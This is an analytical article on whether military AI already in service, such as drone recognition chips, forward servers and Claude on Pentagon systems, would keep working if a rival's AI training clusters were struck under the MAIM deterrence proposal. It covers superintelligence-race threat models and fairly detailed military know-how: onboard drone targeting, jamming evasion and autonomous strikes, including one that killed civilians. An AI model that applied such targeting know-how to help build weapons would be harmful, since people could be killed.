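# Would military AI already in the field survive strikes on a rival's training clusters?

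## Where military AI is trained and where it runs

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that otherwise require human sight or judgement, such as identifying vehicles in drone video, merging reports from many radars, sorting intelligence and drafting plans. Fielded AI means the systems already in service. Developers train the underlying models for nearly all of these systems in data centres, but much of the software runs elsewhere, in command posts or on drones.

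Since 2025 some strategists have argued that states can deter a rival's bid for dominance in AI by threatening the data centres on which its programme depends. The most violent form of that threat is a compute strike, a physical attack that destroys or disables those data centres. A successful strike could leave a state without its largest training clusters, the groups of linked AI chips on which its developers produce the biggest models. Some of its AI-enabled forces might then stop working within hours, others might get worse over the following months, and others might be unaffected. The effect on each system depends mostly on where its computation happens and how often it has to be updated.

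The question arises from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal put forward in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into a permanent advantage, and that capable states would threaten to preemptively sabotage any project they saw as an imminent danger to their survival. The projects in question aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. The sabotage could range from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical damage that disables data centres, and only the physical damage would be a compute strike. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine,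 but according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, MAIM does not deter through the threat of retaliatory strikes. The target is a model that does not exist yet, so any effect on the AI that the rival's army already has is incidental, though it bears on the arguments for and against MAIM.

### Training, inference and weights

An AI model of the current kind is a very long list of numbers, its weights, together with a rule for combining them with an input. In symbols it computes y = f(x; w), where x is the input (a camera frame, say, or a question), y is the output and w stands for the weights. Training is the search for a good w. The developer starts from more or less random numbers, runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error L, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

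w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) measures how the error changes with each weight, and η is a small step size. The developer then repeats the step, often millions of times. A single chip would take too long to train a large model, so developers spread each step over many chips, which have to exchange partial results before the next step can begin. The chips therefore sit together on fast links, which makes the largest training sites conspicuous targets. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, put training clusters at over 100,000 graphics processors and expect a single training run to soon need up to a gigawatt, enough to power a city.

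Inference is the use of the finished model on new inputs, with the weights no longer changing. An input goes through the calculation once, though a language model repeats this for each word or fragment of a word that it produces. The machine only has to hold the weights in memory and do the arithmetic fast enough. It doesn't need training data or a connection to the training cluster. The weights are a file, so anyone with a copy stored elsewhere and a big enough machine can still run the model after the cluster is destroyed.

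The size of the computer needed to run a model varies widely. In *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Jacob Wentz distinguishes large general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, which run in the cloud because they serve millions of people at once, from smaller models for a single domain, which engineers can compress to fit a processor such as Nvidia's Jetson. They usually do this by training a small model to copy a large one (distillation) and storing the weights with fewer bits (quantization). An edge device is a computer of this kind that sits on the platform itself and runs a model without a network. A forward node is the next size up, a rugged server or a data centre in a container that travels with a unit or a ship.

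The best public evidence that a military AI model can run without its developer comes from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in a public statement of February 2026 Anthropic listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses. Anthropic would not let the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Department declared the company a supply-chain risk, partly because it feared that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation.

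In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026), the judge found that once Claude is on the Department's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what the Department's staff type into it. If the company had kept that control, a state that lost its AI laboratories might have lost its fielded models too. The model is static and does not degrade or change on its own. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. These findings rest on the company's own declarations, which it had every reason to make. But its opponent had the model and a strong motive to prove the declarations wrong, and offered no evidence against them.

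Anthropic has since lost a parallel case in Washington under a different statute. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argued that the company can influence how its models work for the Department only before deployment. The appeals court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority held that the Department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would manipulate Claude's design. That fear concerns changes made before delivery, so it does not change the earlier finding about delivered models.

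How much an army depends on an AI vendor varies by customer. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful use in real time and can sometimes intervene, so an army using a model through the vendor's ordinary service would depend on the vendor far more than one with its own copy. A model that can run without its maker may still need a data centre. The Department's version of Claude runs on the platforms of cloud providers and contractors, so those servers have to stay intact and powered, and officers have to be able to connect to them.

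### Four layers of computing

Clara Kaluderovic, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues in *The coming compute war in Ukraine* (March 2026) that Ukraine, and any army that means to use autonomous systems in large numbers, needs computing in four layers. Her scheme deals with where the servers stand and what links a force needs to use them.

| Layer | Where it sits | What it does | Connection it assumes |
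|---|---|---|---|
| Allied cloud | Large data centres, mostly in friendly countries | Model training, gathering of very large data sets, pattern analysis across the whole theatre, long-term intelligence work | Reliable links with high bandwidth |
| Domestic data centres | Inside the country, ideally in hardened buildings | Theatre-level coordination, regional sensor fusion (combining many sensors' reports into one picture), command and control, logistics planning | Links within the country, for work that cannot wait on a distant cloud or risk losing it |
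| Forward nodes | Containers or hardened sites with brigades and battalions | Tactical coordination, passing targets from sensors to weapons, control of hundreds of drones and vehicles | Local links to the units; the higher networks may be down |
| On-platform chips | Inside drones, ground vehicles and sensors | Obstacle avoidance, target recognition, formation keeping | None |

Limited bandwidth, as well as jamming, pushes work down the table. One high-definition drone feed takes about ten megabits per second, and a Starlink satellite terminal can send up only ten to thirty. A commander with hundreds of drones cannot stream their video to a distant server, so a nearer computer has to process it first. The lower layers are also fairly cheap. Kaluderovic puts the cost of a forward node able to manage a battalion's autonomous systems at perhaps two million dollars, or five million with hardening,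 backup power and cooling. For the bottom layer she points to interceptor drones that Ukraine began producing in quantity in late 2025, each with an optical module that costs less than a smartphone. Once the module locks on to a Russian drone, the interceptor cuts its radio link and flies the rest of the way alone, leaving no signal to jam.

She opens with an imagined battle that shows what the upper layers add. A Ukrainian commander launches eight hundred drones, and eighteen minutes later Russian jamming cuts their link to the Western cloud. The drones keep flying on the instructions they already have. Ukrainian sensors see the Russian guns move, but nothing can redirect the strike drones in time. The scenario illustrates the difference between a platform's ability to function alone and a force's ability to act as a whole, which are easy to confuse. Wentz makes a similar point in the CSIS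 commentary, where he treats edge computing as a layer of resilience under central command, not a substitute for it.

Kaluderovic is writing about severed links, so her scheme needs some care when applied to destroyed clusters. Jamming cuts a unit off from everything above the break for as long as it lasts, but leaves the data centres intact. A compute strike destroys machines at the top and leaves the links and lower layers intact. A unit that can fight through jamming should therefore also get through the first days of a compute strike. But a unit that stops when its link drops would not necessarily stop after a compute strike, because the server it depends on may be nowhere near a training cluster.

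Ukraine's top layer is abroad, where Russia could not strike it without starting a much wider war. The United States and China keep most of their data centres within their own borders, according to the Modern War Institute article, and some of the very large campuses now under construction are meant for both training and inference. In such countries, the top two layers of the table may share a site, a substation and a cooling plant. An attack meant only to stop the next model could then also take down services that military staffs were using that day. Whether this would happen in a given country depends on details of particular buildings that are mostly not public.

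Russia seems to have partly considered such dangers in choosing where to run its military AI. Kaluderovic writes that it accepts less capable computing to keep it at home, on fibre-optic lines that are hard to jam, but must then defend the buildings against drones and missiles. She advises the United States to instead buy weapons that run target identification and terminal guidance (steering over the last stretch to the target) on their own hardware. The more armies take that advice, the less of their equipment a compute strike could disable.

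### Lost at once, fading, delayed

A strike's effects appear on three time scales, and most disagreement about its value is easier to follow when these are kept separate.

Strikes would immediately disable some functions, namely those that rely on the struck machines while in use, such as a planning tool whose model runs in the building that was hit. After the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026, Iranian missiles and drones struck three Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and banks and payment platforms in the region lost digital services. A month later another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. The Modern War Institute article names civilian customers but no military function that failed. The episode therefore shows how quickly a hosted service can fail, but it is weak evidence about armed forces, which may keep spare capacity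 elsewhere.

Others would become less effective over weeks or months. A static model loses accuracy as the things it has to recognise change, for example through new camouflage, new jamming or vehicles missing from its training data. Engineers call this model drift. Kaluderovic describes Ukrainian drone units whose technique works on Monday, meets a Russian counter by Friday and has changed again by the next Monday. Her example covers tactics and ordinary software as well as AI, so it does not measure how fast a trained model loses accuracy, but it does suggest that a force unable to update anything would be at a disadvantage within weeks. Losing the big clusters might not stop the updates, since a small model may need only a small machine for retraining.

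The last group is models that do not exist yet, which a strike would delay. MAIM is meant to cause this delay, but fighting units would be the last to feel it. A new version of Claude has to be trained from the beginning, then go through security tests and independent evaluation by the cloud providers and the Department before anyone may use it. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months". A source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosts Claude on secure networks, told the magazine that exchanging one model for another is simple. The slow part is getting approvals and rebuilding everything that people have attached to the old model, and in March the Department gave its own offices 180 days to remove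 Claude. Forces that adopt new models at this pace would keep using the old ones for months even without an attack.

One weapon can fall under all three headings. An interceptor drone that locks on with its own chip would still hit its target after a strike. Its crew might lose the regional air picture that tells them where to send it, if the strike destroyed the building where the fusion software ran. The interceptor's recognition model would lose accuracy as enemy drones changed in appearance, unless somebody retrained it on the remaining computers. A successor that depended on a much larger model would come late or not at all.

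## Three views of what a strike on AI compute would do to a rival's forces

Writers on military AI tend to stress one part of that interceptor's story, and their emphases lead to three views of a compute strike. Some stress the drone that still hits its target, which suggests that the rival's forces would fight on much as before. Others stress the lost air picture and the ageing software, which suggests that the forces would fight on with worse coordination and slower learning. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang focus on the successor that never arrives. On their view, the condition of the rival's existing forces hardly matters, because the strike is meant to prevent something that does not exist yet. Most of these writers were discussing jamming, procurement or the case for building data centres rather than compute strikes, so applying their arguments to strikes takes an extra step.

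### Forces that carry their own computing

The main premise for the view that forces would fight on comes from a March 2026 Modern War Institute article by Kyle Dotterrer, an army captain and research scientist at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. He expects many American military capabilities to run in data centres owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But ships, aircraft, forward bases and platforms in jammed areas cannot count on reaching those data centres, so they need "a pool of compute that isn't served by commercial datacenters". This pool uses different hardware, with its own power budget and engineering compromises, and a strike on a distant data centre would not touch it. Armies are building the pool because links fail, and its survival after a compute strike would be a side effect.

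Speed is another reason armed forces often put computers close to the point of use or on the weapon itself. In its legal analysis of Iran's attacks on the Amazon data centres, Just Security calls latency, the time data take to travel, the main obstacle to using AI in operations where timing matters. Wentz's CSIS commentary gives the examples of a radar that classifies an incoming drone at once and a vehicle sensor that recognises the pattern of an ambush. He also describes drones in Ukraine whose onboard software lets several aircraft coordinate routes and strikes without a distant server. If such software works at scale, some coordination would survive a strike along with the individual weapons. The Chinese arms industry has also staged large swarm demonstrations, though Wentz says it is unclear how much of the processing happens on the drones.

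Dotterrer also compares AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for decades, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons, because enriched uranium is scarce and governments can withhold it. AI chips, by contrast, are sold around the world, and developers publish many of their methods and even finished models. He uses the comparison to warn Americans that they cannot keep their lead through secrecy. It also applies to strikes, since destroying a cluster would not remove the published methods or the copies of models held elsewhere.

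These premises imply that the rival could hit back with the weapons it had the day before, because those weapons hold their own chips and copies of the weights, which the strike would not destroy. The attacker would have started a fight with a fully armed opponent in order to delay a model. No deterrence writer seems to have put the argument that plainly.

Two AI policy analysts, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, come close to the question in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They argue that a rival can steal weights, spread its computing over many places and rebuild what it has lost. They also think that fear of the response might deter a state from striking data centres. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear reply to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they expect a missile strike on a data centre to be even more provocative. This argument assumes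 that the struck country's forces would still work. But Wildeford and Delaney say it is unclear whether the ability to retaliate would survive a first attack, because nobody knows what attacks by advanced AI would look like or whether they could break through defences. That is a separate worry from the loss of data centres. A reader who replied in defence of MAIM addressed the question more directly, writing that sabotaging a rival's AI project would not in general stop the rival from sabotaging yours.

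The argument is weakest where it generalizes from some weapons to the whole force. Chips on a drone don't help a headquarters whose planning software runs in the building that the attacker hit. Dotterrer concedes that operational AI needs inference constantly and at scale, and that turning a general model into a tool for target recognition or decision support "demands sustained access to large quantities of compute". His article therefore supports the claim that fielded weapons would survive, but also gives some support to the view that the forces using them would get worse.

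### Forces that depend on a centre

Kaluderovic states that second expectation most compactly, writing that computing on the platform alone "sacrifices coordination, learning, and adaptation that require centralized processing". Without coordination, a drone that recognises a gun can attack it, but it gets no report that another drone hit the same gun a minute ago, or that a better target has appeared ten kilometres away. Some machine has to collect the reports, decide which drone goes where and send the orders. Kaluderovic estimates that three million dollars spent on a node that lets five hundred platforms work together would buy far more than the same sum spent on extra drones without coordination. The estimate is her judgement, not the result of a trial, but the reasoning is sound.

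Losing a computing centre would affect learning and adaptation more slowly. Kaluderovic argues that Ukrainian drone units, which change their techniques weekly, need computers to run experiments, test at large scale and send each new version to thousands of platforms at once. A force that lost those computers could keep flying its drones, but its next version would arrive after the enemy's next countermeasure. She also says that advanced systems without infrastructure become "inert hardware". That is too strong for the interceptors in her own article, which work without a link once they have locked on.

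David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general and dean of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, makes a similar case about a whole military. In *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*, Ma (2026) reports Deptula's argument that data infrastructure will connect long-range munitions, combat aircraft, space systems, missile defences and drones. "A shortfall in data storage and computing capacity could be catastrophic," Deptula wrote. He argues that the side that senses, decides and acts fastest will win, and that this takes enormous quantities of intelligence, logistics and targeting data, and enough computing capacity to train AI on all of it.

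Ma also quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, on what the dispute with Anthropic taught him about the department's reliance on AI for processing intelligence. Michael asked himself "what if this software went down" in the next fight. His remark is good evidence that senior officials think some decision-support systems matter in combat. It is weaker evidence about strikes, since he was at least as worried that a safeguard would make the model refuse a request. Deptula wants Americans to accept more data centres at home. His concern is a shortage that builds up over years because too few are built, which differs from the sudden loss of a site that a military already uses.

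Other writers come closer to saying that an attack on data centres would weaken an army. Vogt and Kollars, in the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, list disrupting military operations among the reasons an adversary might attack a data centre, and add that a single attack harms every organisation that relies on the site. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. As armies adopt them, it becomes plausible that an adversary would target the data centres that train and serve them, much as Cold War planners listed airfields, missile silos and their supporting facilities as targets.

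Kaluderovic gets closest to an outright claim, in a passage about Russia. She thinks it would be exceedingly difficult to cut Russia off from its computing altogether, but calls degrading its critical operational nodes "a highly viable threat". But those nodes are the servers Russian forces use to run their operations, and she does not say that Russia trains its models there.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "centralized", which can describe a container parked behind a brigade or a data centre that serves a whole theatre of war. A strike on training clusters would take away coordination only if it hit those sites as well. The effect also depends on how much spare capacity a country has. Kaluderovic counts about 58 data centres in Ukraine and 251 in Russia, while Dotterrer gives over four thousand for the United States and roughly four hundred for China. These counts are at best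 a rough guide to spare capacity, because most ordinary data centres lack the chips, power and cooling that large AI models need.

### A strike aimed at a future monopoly

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from a different fear, which has little to do with anyone's present army. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if one state alone had AI that could do the work of the best scientists and engineers, it could design new weapons and field them faster than anyone else could respond, and it might become able to disarm a nuclear power. An American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. This fear gives rivals a motive for sabotage.

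They expect the dangerous jump to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development with full autonomy. Wildeford and Delaney object that the United States and China are only months apart, so neither is likely to gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into one that nobody can close. They think the recursion would probably take months to years, which would leave rivals time to act.

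They argue that sabotage is feasible because the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and too hot to hide easily underground. Security at most laboratories is also lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. They conclude that states have both the motive and the means, and so will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. MAIM is meant to make the threat orderly. Under MAIM, states would say in advance what they would not tolerate, begin with milder interventions, and agree on ways to inspect each other's projects. A strike on compute is one of the harsher interventions.

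MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so it does not target the rival's fielded forces. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme before it produced a weapon. A MAIM strike succeeds if it stops the project, even if the rival can launch just as many drones the next day.

Unsurprisingly, Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss models already in service. Their essay mentions drones once, in a list of possible superweapons that also includes missile defences and destructive cyberweapons. The survival of the rival's forces arguably helps their case. They describe the threat of sabotage as an effort to preserve "some balance of power", and a state that keeps its army and nuclear weapons after losing a cluster has less reason to think its existence is at stake. That state could also hit back, but Hendrycks and Khoja say little about this beyond arguing that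 the risk of conflict comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM.

Erica Lonergan's description of the proposal shows how easily the two aims can be confused. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats it as a prime example of hype about military AI. She says that on this view a rival's progress toward superintelligence could open the way to "a disarming preventive strike". In nuclear strategy, a disarming strike destroys the weapons the other side would use to respond. If she means the sabotage of an AI project, "disarming" overstates the effect, since sabotage would remove a possible future weapon and leave the existing ones in place.

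The monopoly that Hendrycks and his co-authors fear is in dispute. Pimpale (2026) supports them in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation. Two papers from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, accept that the race is dangerous but reject the remedy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint to threats of preventive war. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* estimates that a strike would gain roughly one to five years. If a strike would gain little time, or if no monopoly is coming, its effect on present forces becomes one of the main things left to weigh.

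### Four points in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about four questions: where each class of system runs inference, how much ability a small local model keeps, how fast a model loses value once it stops being updated, and what the attacker wants. The first three are factual, though armies keep many of the relevant facts secret. The fourth is about intentions, which no technical test can settle.

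Where inference happens has to be established separately for each system, because "military AI" covers a recognition model on a drone, a fusion server in a bunker and a language model in a contractor's cloud. Useful evidence would include contracts that specify onboard processing, exercises in which commanders switch off the data centres as well as the radio links, and above all real outages. If an army lost a major hosting site and its units carried on, people who expect fielded forces to get worse should change their minds about that kind of system. If the outage stopped targeting or air defence, people who expect those forces to keep working should reconsider. Iran's attacks on the Amazon data centres might have been such a test, but the lawyers at Just Security did not know whether any state in the conflict was using the sites for military purposes.

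Moving a model to local hardware usually means making it smaller, which may make it less capable. The loss might be slight for a model that only has to tell a tank from a lorry, but serious for one that has to read thousands of intelligence reports and propose a plan. Dotterrer is optimistic about the general trend, writing that the abilities of the best models become available on consumer-grade hardware within twelve months. A useful test would compare a large model with its compressed version on the same military task under the same conditions. General benchmark scores would help less, because a model can do well on them and still fail at the job an army needs it to do.

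A frozen model can lose value through the model drift described earlier. It can also work as well as ever but fall behind as the enemy's AI improves. Field records of accuracy over several months without retraining would help measure drift, and contests between forces with older and newer models would show how much of a disadvantage an older model is. If a unit can correct drift by retraining on a few machines instead of a huge cluster, drift would not make the destruction of large clusters decisive.

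The effect of a strike probably depends heavily on the type of model. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, contrasts the narrow systems that the Pentagon has fielded for years, which do one task and stay fixed, with generative models, which write text or produce images, do many tasks and "change constantly". The court record in the Anthropic case, however, describes each version of Claude as static, so the change comes from new versions. An army that built its routines around frequent replacement would be affected sooner if releases stopped than one that kept a tested model for years. According to Dotterrer, the Pentagon now has a directive to integrate commercial models within thirty days of their public release. If the services managed that, they would gain speed but have more to lose when the releases stopped.

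Whether a strike succeeds depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants only to delay superintelligence can regard the survival of the rival's drones as a drawback, because the rival might retaliate, or even as a reassurance, because it limits escalation. An attacker who wants an advantage in a war already under way would regard the drones' survival as failure. Vogt and Kollars think Iran struck data centres to punish American companies and the regional organisations that stored data with them, and to threaten more attacks if it did not get its way. They also suggest that China, in a war over Taiwan, might want to seize the AI data centres there intact, which would rule out a destructive strike on those sites.

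States rarely publish such intentions, so outsiders would have to infer them from declared red lines and the kinds of site a state threatens. A threat limited to projects that attempt an intelligence recursion would fit the aims of Hendrycks and Khoja. A threat against every data centre with a military customer would be much harder to tell from preparation for an ordinary war. Intentions are also harder to infer where training clusters and command software share buildings, because a state that loses both may reasonably suspect that the attacker meant to hit both. Wildeford and Delaney mention an agreement to make AI development infrastructure more specialised as one way of upholding MAIM. Such an agreement would presumably make it easier to halt training without disrupting the services that armies use every day, and easier for the struck state to believe that the attacker meant only to halt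 training.

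## Drones that recognise targets on board

Investigators can find out where inference happens more easily for attack drones than for any other military AI system, because they can open the wreckage and see which computer is inside. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, where both armies use millions of drones and jam each other's radio links. Jamming is the main reason for putting AI on drones. A drone flown by radio usually misses if the link fails in the last few hundred metres, but a small onboard computer can complete the approach without the pilot.

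The most detailed public account is CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which Kateryna Bondar, a fellow at the think tank, published in March 2025. She based it on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She concluded that AI then performed some tasks, but full autonomy had not reached the battlefield.

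### What the onboard computer does

A drone needs to know its own position on the way to the target. Both armies jam satellite navigation, so some drones store satellite or terrain images, and the onboard computer matches them against the camera's view, which requires no radio link. Some of Ukraine's long-range drones use this method on routes that can have more than a thousand waypoints, which take them around air defences and through a belt of jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the border.

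Near the target, a recognition model checks each video frame and marks whatever resembles the objects in its training data, such as tanks, lorries or artillery. Bondar puts the average range in combat at about one kilometre, up from 300 metres in earlier versions.

In most of the systems she describes, an operator then watches the video, picks out the target and locks the software on to it with a switch. This stage needs the link to carry the video to the operator and the command to the drone. After the lock, terminal guidance takes over, and one program tracks the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone. The portable jammers that protect valuable vehicles and guns reach only about 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that locks on from further away can cross the jammed zone without its operator.

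The drone's link to its operator therefore matters most between take-off and locking onto a target, though one widely used Ukrainian system can fly part of that stretch without it. If jamming breaks the connection, the operator can switch on a mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area.

On the Lyutyi, a long-range drone reportedly responsible for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, software by contrast flies parts of the route and a person does most of the steering on the final approach, sometimes more than 1,200 kilometres from the front. Ukrainian officials would not tell Bondar how the operators stay in contact. Whatever the method, the Lyutyi depends on long-distance communications that a small drone does not need.

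The small drones do not use a data centre at any stage of the flight. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that they run on cheap chips, and they often start from open-source vision software, which would remain available after a strike. The founder of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told Bondar that its guidance module costs about $50 to $100, camera included. Small models can also be more accurate: a team in Ukraine's defence ministry that built software to analyse drone footage got much better accuracy from several specialised models than from a single comprehensive one. Drone models of this sort are therefore not cut-down copies of a giant model, and they would lose nothing directly if the giant models disappeared.

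### How much computing one attack takes

A chip can run a recognition model in flight if it finishes each camera frame before the next one arrives. Suppose the model needs N arithmetic operations for each frame, the chip completes s operations a second, and the camera delivers f frames a second. The chip then keeps up if

N / s ≤ 1 / f

The left side is the time the chip spends on a frame, and the right side is the time between frames. The speed s is what the chip achieves in practice. This is usually well below the advertised speed, so a measured time per frame is a better guide.

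Scaleout Systems, a Swedish AI start-up, tested a drone in the snow at Karlskoga at −18 °C and described the results in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. The drone ran YOLOv8 Nano, a small model that finds objects in images, on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a computer board that hobbyists can buy. Scaleout claimed that the system processed 30 frames a second with a delay of about 30 milliseconds while the drone flew at about 20 metres a second.

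At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, so a model that takes 30 milliseconds per frame can just keep up. A model that needed twice as many operations would take about 60 milliseconds on the same board and process about 16 frames a second. At 30 frames a second, the drone flies about 0.7 metres between frames. Bondar puts the delay on an operator's radio link at two to three seconds, during which the same drone would fly 40 to 60 metres. This difference helps explain why onboard guidance is so useful against moving vehicles, even without jamming.

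An approach from 500 metres at this speed would last 25 seconds and use 750 frames, so one small board would do all the recognition for the final attack in that time. Destroying training clusters with upwards of 100,000 processors would not slow the board down.

Scaleout's software also guided a strike at a winter demonstration in 2026 by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors. The drone located several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most important, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320. People had set the conditions for an attack in advance, and a pilot stood by in case something went wrong, but the mission needed no communications.

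These are a company's claims about its own product. The frame rate was not measured during the strike, which was separate from the Karlskoga test. No enemy was hiding the vehicle or shooting at the drone, and no order from a NATO army or use in combat has followed so far. The demonstration is good evidence that the computing fits on the aircraft, but poor evidence of how often such a drone would pick the right target in a war.

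### Hit rates, and how many drones have AI

Bondar reports that autonomous navigation in Ukraine raises the share of drone strikes that succeed from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but they are estimates by people who use or sell the systems, not trial results. The gain is smaller for very skilled pilots, who already succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time by hand, so software can at most roughly double or treble their rate. A strike counts as a success if the drone arrives within what operators call a reasonable radius, which may leave a tank damaged but not destroyed.

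Bondar's other figures are at least consistent with these. The average number of drones needed per hit is one divided by the success rate, which gives seven to ten drones at 10 to 15 per cent and fewer than two at 70 to 80 per cent. She was told of eight or nine drones per target without the software and one or two with it.

A Ukrainian test in September 2026 was a more independent check. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports that the ministry and Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, gave seven manufacturers the same task. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven manufacturers met the pass mark of two successes in three attempts.

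If each attempt has a probability p of hitting, the chance of at least two hits in three attempts is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. At p = 75 per cent, the middle of Bondar's higher range, the chance is 84 per cent, and about six of seven manufacturers would pass. At p = 15 per cent, it is 6 per cent, and most likely none would pass. The result fits the higher range well, but seven manufacturers is a small sample. The published conditions include no jamming, decoys or enemy fire, so the hit rate in battle is probably lower.

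The improvement would survive a strike on training clusters, but only on drones that have the software. Few did in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. According to Trench Art, AI guidance spread widely on short-range quadcopters in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

Ukraine does not seem to publish the share of its drone hits that involve AI guidance for 2026, but some of its other figures limit it. The ministry announced in September that AI-guided hits had increased tenfold since the start of the year, without giving the starting number. Kyiv Independent (2026), using ministry data, reported that monthly hits by drones of all kinds rose from 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June. If the tenfold rise refers to monthly hits, and the total has stayed near its June level,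 there were at most about 20,000 AI-guided hits in January, because ten times a larger number would exceed the current total. The AI-guided share would then have grown roughly fivefold. It could now be about 5 per cent if it was 1 per cent in January, or well over half if it was 15 per cent.

There is a firmer figure for the Hornet drone. A defence source told Janes (2026), the defence publisher, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, most of them with AI guidance. The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres, which makes it more important than its numbers alone would. But three months at June's rate would bring about 600,000 hits of all kinds, and Hornets would account for only about 2 per cent of them even if every one had hit something.

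A drone that a pilot flies by hand, with no recognition software, doesn't depend on AI compute. Many of these drones avoid jamming by replacing the radio link with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that cable drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. At a CSIS event, *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), Bondar called the cable a much simpler solution than AI. The heavy spool reduces what the drone can carry, but an army whose AI guidance stopped working could fall back on cables.

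### The Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia

The Russian evidence is more direct because it comes from captured hardware. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front, and one of them killed three civilians. The New York Times reported on 24 August that this drone had flown without a human pilot, citing Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the investigators who examined the wreckage. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that Russia makes in large numbers.

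Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) explains why the investigators believe this. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, which cost a few hundred dollars each and are from the same family as the board in Scaleout's test. Russia had not encrypted the module, so the experts could examine the terrain images stored for navigation and code that they said showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

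They think an operator programs the drone to fly to a site such as a petrol station, and the software selects a particular object when the drone gets near, probably a propane tank. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that in this attack the drone failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there.

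How autonomous these drones are remains uncertain. All the physical evidence comes from one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters photographed Nvidia modules in two drones that had failed to explode, but their article doesn't show wreckage from the drone that killed the three people. DroneXL points out that a missing antenna proves little, since an older autopilot can also fly to fixed coordinates without a radio link, though it adds that such a drone would not need an Nvidia Jetson. But a Jetson could be there only to match terrain images, so the strongest sign that software picked the final target is the list of target types in the code. Even if it did, people had chosen the site and the kinds of object to attack. DroneXL also cites Vadym Kushnikov, of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, who regards the drone as a tool that people programmed in advance, with software that learned from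 simulations which objects to seek.

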